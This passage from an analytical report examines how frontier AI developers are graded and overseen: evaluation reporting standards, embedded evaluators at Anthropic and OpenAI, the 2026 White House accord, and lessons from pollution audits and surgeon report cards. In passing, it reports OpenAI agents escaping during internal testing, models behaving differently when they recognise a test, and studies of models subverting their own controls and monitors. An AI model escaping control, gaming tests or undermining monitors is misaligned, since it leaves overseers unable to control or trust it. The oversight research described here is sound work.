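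Vague commitments make a company harder to sue and also harder to grade, because people using the same criteria may read them differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, and the ambiguous wording of the commitments was a main source of the scorers' initial disagreements.

Graders influence what companies disclose by choosing the criteria. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so adding an indicator can get companies to disclose a fact they hadn't published. It can also draw effort away from disclosing facts the index doesn't cover. In the 2025 index, disclosing energy use, carbon emissions and water use earns a point each, the same as disclosing risk thresholds. This weighting is reasonable for a general index of openness,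 but it makes IBM's score of 95 a poor guide to safety for a reader worried about biological weapons.

Graders have less control than developers, because anyone can publish a rival ranking and companies can ignore every ranking. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. If that is right, a ranking can stop a company from falling far behind its rivals, but it won't do much when they all become more secretive at once.

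### Standards for reporting an evaluation

Developers can also use a checklist to decide what to include before they publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover six categories: the danger the test concerns, how graders mark it, how the developer got the model to perform at its best, the results, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation.

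In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which all three had helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually scored each test separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Quality also varied within reports. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

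Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format with one correct choice per question, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format because it hadn't been published when OpenAI wrote the report, but a warning that the easier format might hide differences would have helped.

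Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. Both comparisons are fair, but only the comparison with experts makes the model's scores sound alarming.

None of the three reports described evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's risk. A developer could publish an indicative set of results that would raise its concern and explain any later revisions to that set, since Reed and colleagues don't ask companies to commit to a fixed number.

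The study covers three reports from spring 2025 and one kind of test, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. Newer cards can be very long. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards. But long cards aren't necessarily balanced. In a sample of 100 model cards, the *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories in more than 90%, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

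A developer could meet every STREAM criterion for a test that measures the wrong thing, although readers would have a better chance of noticing. Some details, such as the exact questions about a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish. The developer can still get credit for these if a third party reads the full version and publicly vouches for it. How much that reassures readers should depend on the third party's access and independence.

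## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

An outside evaluator can vouch for a developer's unpublished evidence only if the developer lets it see that evidence and report on it. Private contracts set the terms for access and publication, so the public learns about those terms mostly from what evaluators disclose when they announce a project or publish its results. These disclosures describe individual cases, and only at companies that chose to cooperate.

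### From finished models to company offices

Until 2026, an evaluator usually had a short time with a nearly finished model. It sent the model questions through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses, and studied the answers. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for such work to GPT-4 and lists what outsiders examined in GPT-5, including long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Because these tests examined only the model, evaluators learned little about how OpenAI used it internally or whether anyone there would notice if it misbehaved.

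Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of testing only the final version of a model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the attack on Hugging Face supports it, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing and a test of the finished model would have come too late.

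*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) similarly described outside testing as short, voluntary and mostly confined to models near release. It proposed four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time, while one at the highest runs continuously and should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would help readers, because two evaluators can both truthfully report finding no serious problem after examining very different things.

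An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that testing the model from outside would almost certainly have missed.

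The next assessment was less successful, which shows that working on site doesn't guarantee useful access. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

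METR's pilot assessment of four companies early in 2026 was broader. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text that the models write while working out an answer, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote a single public report. Because it was assessing companies rather than particular releases, it could consider models that the public had never seen.

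### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

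"Employee-like" access could mean a salesperson's access or a senior researcher's. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would also get anything else they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing.

OpenAI published its own ideas about outside assessment on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants outsiders to examine its "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and it must state the assumptions and the remaining risk. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the argument. Studies of published documents can't answer the second question.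 But a safety case contains the claims that the company chose to make, so assessors who start from it may give less thought to dangers that the company left out.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

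1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) described the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

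The accord also had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, whereas the Illinois audit law sets a yearly schedule.

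Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a more basic gap. The accord doesn't define who may do the assessing, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the biggest risks. Customers might then mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. But the gap is real, and two companies could meet the same deadline with audits of very different quality.

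### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

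Press reports of the deal emphasised different terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, focused on METR's right to publish its conclusions without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) focused on Anthropic's right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both reports are accurate, because Anthropic can have evidence for METR's conclusions redacted even though it can't block the conclusions themselves.

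Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers. Suppose a team's output doubles after it starts using a new model. The model may have caused this, or the team may have moved on to easier projects. If METR could publish the data, other researchers could look for signs of either explanation. When it can publish only its conclusion, readers no longer have to rely on the company's word, but they still have to trust that METR weighed the two explanations sensibly.

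The arrangement is still a clear improvement on the terms for METR's shorter tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which let Anthropic edit the text. It also didn't prevent the assessment from raising concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build better AI by itself, or from leading to calls for regulation, both of which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes.

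### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the company chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the pilots as part of keeping its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz considers a sign that the company may be retreating to the weaker of the two promises.

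Apollo Research's pilot is the largest of those whose staffing is public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. If all six work full-time, that is 24 months of staff time, compared with three weeks for METR's first visit to Anthropic. They will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

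Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks from early December on a smaller task, reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Because the review covers the measurements themselves, it could help show whether a reassuring score in a system card is justified. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, sets out the terms in unusual detail and notes that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

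In its first assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, still at a preliminary stage, would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

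The table sets the main terms of these agreements beside the steps of control.

| Step of control | Term | What evaluators have agreed to | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Scope | Apollo has four questions about subversion; Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests; METR studies one training run | OpenAI must agree the scope; METR sets priorities within the run |
| Who runs it | Staff approval | OpenAI vets each member of Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | OpenAI |
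| Who pays | Payment | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Transluce, which can refuse a fee |
| Who gets access | Access | METR has employee-like access at Anthropic; Transluce gets a handful of OpenAI models and selected tests, and can ask for more | The developer |
| What is published | Redaction | Developers can seek to remove non-public information; METR, Apollo and Transluce can disclose the effect on their conclusions | The developer on evidence, the evaluator on its conclusions |
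| What is published | Unreleased models | Transluce can test at least one but can't publish the results | OpenAI |
| What is published | Employee statements | Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence | OpenAI, unless Apollo can establish the fact itself |
| What follows from the result | Appeals | Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and to a board committee | OpenAI's leadership and directors |

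Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal therefore counts against the company, as silence does in the economists' models of disclosure, but only if the evaluator knows what to ask for.

The restriction on unreleased models is harder to defend. Transluce will publish only about models that OpenAI has released. If OpenAI held back a model because it was dangerous, the public would learn nothing about it from this assessment, even if staff were using it every day. METR's assessment of four companies drew on tests of internal models, and the companies approved the non-public details, which suggests that a total ban isn't necessary.

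OpenAI can partly answer this objection. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. The directors can therefore ask questions that the public can't. But Transluce has no power to delay a release, so any action depends entirely on the directors.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is sensible but will be hard to enforce. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the company will nearly always have a legitimate-sounding reason to cut an embarrassing passage. Apollo may also explain how the cuts affect its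 conclusions, which is probably the stronger protection.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic says that criminals could use some of the information behind its safety work, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It describes evaluators as a solution because they can examine the evidence privately and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

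By this argument, the reasons for secrecy justify limits on what evaluators publish far more than limits on what they see. Publishing a working attack method is dangerous, but showing it to an evaluator on a company laptop in the company's office is much less so. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on-site is the safer way to examine sensitive systems, since the developer doesn't have to send anything out of the building.

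An evaluator working on a developer's premises may come across trade secrets by accident. To reduce this risk, developers can vet evaluators beforehand, supervise them on site, keep them away from unrelated projects and restrict what they take home. A contract can also impose a cooling-off period, during which a former evaluator may not do certain other work. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

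The assessments also take up busy researchers' time, though standard contracts and a dedicated contact person could reduce the burden. Companies are also cautious because evaluators may find misconduct, which could damage the company's reputation or help someone suing it. California had been investigating OpenAI since August, which may partly explain the company's caution about what its employees tell outsiders. But a finding that exposes a company to a lawsuit may also be what the public most needs to know.

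Developers also want time to repair a fault before an evaluator publishes it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles provide for this. Computer security researchers often allow the same delay, because an attacker could exploit a published fault that the company hadn't yet fixed. But readers may then learn of a danger only after it has passed, so an evaluator should at least report when it found the fault and how long the repair took.

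The sharpest disagreement over OpenAI's pilots was about conversations with staff. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

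OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request a formal statement about something they learned informally.

The rule on formal statements serves OpenAI's fair interest in keeping rumours out of published reports. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitoring system for a week. The engineer may be mistaken, so Apollo can use the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

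That works for an engineer who is willing to talk. But someone who wants to report a manager's bad decision has to use a channel the company can see, and may decide to say nothing. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing information with METR, in a case that remains disputed. The case is poor evidence of how OpenAI treats people who raise safety concerns, because an employer can have good reasons to punish leaks. Even so, other employees may decide it is wiser to avoid evaluators. Slack messages would have shown some of the staff's worries without anyone having to come forward.

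### The argument over METR's independence

If readers have to trust an evaluator's judgement, its ties to the developer matter a great deal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter article from shortly after Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) flatly says that METR is not, and makes five main objections.

The most serious conflict of interest comes from personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but the conflict remains, because even an honest evaluator may hesitate to write a damning report about a friend's work.

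Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. An auditor doesn't need as many people as its client, because it can examine a sample, but METR would struggle to expand the work. The six people at Anthropic are about 17% of METR's staff, and similar teams at four companies would take 24 people, or more than two-thirds of its staff.

The objection about payment is weaker. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges values that use at millions of dollars. Some of it is access that METR needs for evaluations, since an evaluator has to run a model to test it. Free use for METR's other research is closer to a gift, though, and a company could withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

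Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof. The known facts show that the field is small and involves many of the same people and donors, but not that anyone influenced METR's findings.

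The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents, and their American examples rest on statutes or regulations. These precedents are good evidence that inspectors can work inside a company without ruining it, but much weaker support for a system in which the company invites the inspectors.

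Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR found faults in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and in November it published conclusions that led people to demand regulation. A friendly evaluator can evidently still embarrass the company it evaluates, but outsiders can't tell whether a less friendly one would have found more.

Anthropic's other choices can be judged by its own criteria. It says evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. SecureBio would be a poor choice to judge the Anthropic biology tests it helped to build. Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, under which it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture can assign more people to the job than METR and has no obvious friendships to disclose, but it has a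 commercial reason to please Anthropic. Experiments in other industries better show how much such incentives matter.

### Minimum conditions and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that they should all insist on, so that a developer can't simply pick the least demanding. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

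- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts and have no other significant business with the developer. Developers don't own them, govern them or pay them according to their findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each developer hosts more than one organisation and lets them disclose where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only intellectual property, security, public safety, privacy and customers' information.
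- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have some protection against lawsuits and a source of funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the developer's own highly privileged employees see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The signatories include the leaders of evaluation groups such as Transluce, who would benefit from these rules. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have less at stake.

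OpenAI's pilots meet the condition on several viewpoints, at least in the sense that they involve four organisations with different tasks. Transluce has editorial control, takes no payment and can reach a board committee. But it has far less access than a privileged employee, and OpenAI can ask it to redact "other non-public information", a much broader category than the letter allows. Transluce also can't publish anything about internal-only models. Because it takes no fee, OpenAI can't retaliate by withdrawing one, but OpenAI could still decide against the larger assessment planned for 2027.

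AEF-1, the forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The letter cites it as an example of how to make such terms more uniform. Evaluators can use it to record what they were free to do, and Transluce intends to include such a record in its final report. METR and SecureBio are also early adopters.

The standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work, while a checklist such as STREAM covers how to report the test itself. Readers need to know about both, because an evaluator might have excellent working conditions and still choose a bad test, or run a good test on a model that the developer had weakened. If most evaluators reported their conditions in the same format, readers could also compare developers and see which ones refused reasonable conditions.

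However, AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators need access more than any one developer needs a particular evaluator. An evaluator that refuses poor terms may lose the work to a rival that accepts them. The signatories acknowledge this problem and want conditions like those in AEF-1 to become enforceable.

Charnock and colleagues would add duties for the developer. They want evaluations to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months, and they want the developer to publish its response to each set of recommendations and report its progress. A named senior employee would be accountable for that response. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body. These additions matter because the November terms mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish, with few requirements for what OpenAI must do next.

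### Governments and evaluators without privileged access

Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States have also relied mainly on voluntary agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, and published joint reports on both. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each said they had given the two institutes access to safeguards that were not yet public, so that testers could try to break them.

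An institute can offer developers things that a nonprofit can't. Some of its staff can read classified intelligence about weapons, which helps them recognise a dangerous answer, and it can warn ministers or security agencies directly. These advantages also limit what it can publish, because some findings would help attackers and others depend on secret information. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used tests of more than 30 models to describe general trends. This helps policymakers but doesn't let a customer compare two companies.

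CAISI was much more specific about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, publishing a detailed and critical evaluation of several named models in 2025. It could download the models, so it didn't need the company's permission or risk losing future access. Governments have their own interests, so an American agency's report on a Chinese competitor warrants as much caution as a developer's report on itself. Other researchers, however, could download the same models and repeat the tests.

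The European Commission is the main exception because it can now demand access, but there is little evidence yet of how it will use this power or how much it will publish.

Contracts can stop an evaluator from checking a result, and so can having someone else run the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) examined twelve African projects and three international joint tests. In the joint tests, the participants who led the work also ran the models. A partner who contributes questions in Swahili, for example, can influence what a test covers, but can't try a different prompt, repeat a surprising result or check for errors if someone else runs the model.

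Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators with enough skill and computing power can repeat each other's work on openly available models without permission, but a second evaluator of a closed model needs its own agreement with the developer.

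## What experiments and audits in other industries show

The disclosure laws on frontier AI can't serve as controlled experiments, because each one applies to every developer above its threshold and leaves no comparable group without a duty to disclose. Comparing the same companies before and after a law took effect wouldn't help much, since their models and the public pressure on the companies changed at the same time. Researchers have had better conditions in other fields. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator let them decide by lottery which industrial plants could choose their own auditors.

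### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, much as AI developers in Illinois will from 2028. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in water and air, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while taking all the readings at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

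Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the Board in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
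- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.

In the second year the pool also paid auditors for accuracy. Those whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

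Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid | Assigned auditor, central pool |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
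| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully where the plant had not chosen them, so better auditors can't explain the change.

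The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.10), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

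The cuts came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The Board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

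Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at plants under the old rules. These patterns suggest that the bonus and the repeat readings each helped, but neither comes from a randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. An auditor whose readings were never repeated could take the higher fee and still sell the plant a good report, and lenient auditors would keep getting work if plants still chose who audited them.

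Gujarat later adopted only part of the system tested in the trial. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the trial, the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, after waiting three years for court approval. Four years later it still had not introduced the on-site repeat readings, and officials were checking the auditors' paperwork instead. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors may have contributed. The omission is worrying because it left the state with a system that the trial had never tested, without the part most likely to catch a false report.

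The trial changed who ran the measurement, who paid for it and who got access. It did not change what was measured or what followed from the result, because the state had already set legal limits and penalties. AI developers mostly decide both themselves. The trial is good evidence against letting a company pick and pay its auditor, but it can't show whether an honest audit against a company's own safety framework would make anyone safer.

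### Whether people notice silence

In economists' account of unravelling, nearly every company would publish its test results if customers assumed the worst of any company that withheld them. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School.

In each of 45 rounds, the computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

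| Secret number | Senders who reported it, no feedback | Senders who reported it, feedback every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% |
| 4 | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 97% | 95% |

Without feedback, receivers guessed 2.24 on average when senders stayed silent, but the true average was 1.73. Senders with a 1 gained the most from silence, since receivers guessed only 1.25 when these senders reported their number. Senders with a 2 gained very little, because receivers also guessed slightly too high when senders reported.

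People learned to distrust silence only when they saw the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds with such feedback, the average guess after a silence was 1.50 and the true average was 1.46. Letting people play both roles made little difference, and receivers' mistakes were about as costly when the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten. Near the end, the researchers also showed some players how often senders had reported each number, but guesses after a silence did not fall at all in the group that had played without feedback.

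Earlier experiments gave the theory more support. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which buyers competed for goods at auction, and both prices and disclosure unraveled. Competition between buyers may penalize sellers who withhold information in a way that a single guess does not. The Harvard experiment also left out publication costs and senders who have no result, so it isolates the reader's mistake and probably understates how much real companies withhold. The researchers varied the feedback, roles and stakes, but always let the sender choose whether to publish.

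Buyers of AI models are more like the players who got no feedback, because they seldom find out what a missing test would have shown. Specialist critics who read every system card may do better. A yearly transparency index shows how often companies disclose, much like the summary statistics that did not help in the laboratory. A label beside the missing result, such as "tested but withheld", might work better, though the experiment did not include one.

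### Surgeons' report cards

Compulsory publication also has problems. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how patients fared after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examines the effects using national data on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

A surgeon can improve a published death rate by operating better or by avoiding patients who are likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, or 2.8% of patients. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk group, the expected number falls to 1.8 out of 90, or 2.0%, even though the surgeon is no more skilled. Statisticians can adjust for how ill patients are, but doctors often know things about their patients that are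 not in the data.

Hospitals did respond in this way. According to Dranove and colleagues, they offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. One benefit of the cards was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. On balance, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients, and concluded that the cards did harm "at least in the short run".

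The two states weren't chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat trial. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out another difficulty, that patients choose surgeons at the same time as surgeons choose patients. The short-run qualification also matters because hospitals might improve their surgery over a longer period.

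The report cards changed what hospitals had to publish but left them free to decide whom to treat. AI developers have a similar freedom. A company can avoid a public report on a worrying model by keeping the model for internal use, where the American state laws require only confidential summaries. A developer can also raise a model's safety score by making it refuse any question that looks risky, including reasonable ones from people who are ill. Regulators who publish a score should therefore also monitor the models and users it leaves out.

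Publishing ratings can also make officials pay more attention to the plants they regulate. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, the pollution regulator rates large plants from one to five stars and publishes the ratings. J-PAL reports that, in a pilot, plants with a public rating were more likely to receive a legally actionable letter from the regulator. This result doesn't show that the air got cleaner.

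### Why sustainability raters disagree

Several agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and investors have long complained that the ratings conflict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies, including MSCI, S&P Global and Moody's. It sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories in order to divide the disagreement into three parts. The AI examples in the table are parallels from studies of tests and safety documents.

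| Source of disagreement | Share | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: different indicators for the same thing | 56% | Two refusal tests rank the same models differently |
| Scope: different things included | 38% | One grader counts safety research, another only the written framework |
| Weight: different importance given to each thing | 6% | One index gives energy use as many points as risk thresholds, another might not |

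A common set of weights would have removed very little of the disagreement among sustainability ratings. People who dislike a ranking still often attack its weights, because they are easy to see and change. The share of disagreement that comes from each source may be different for AI ratings. For example, dropping one group of criteria put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in SaferAI's comparison of frameworks.

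Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's general opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. An AI evaluator that admires a developer might similarly read an ambiguous result in the developer's favour, even if nobody is paying it. The study was observational, so the researchers compared agencies that had already made different decisions about what to measure and how, and did not vary any step of control themselves.

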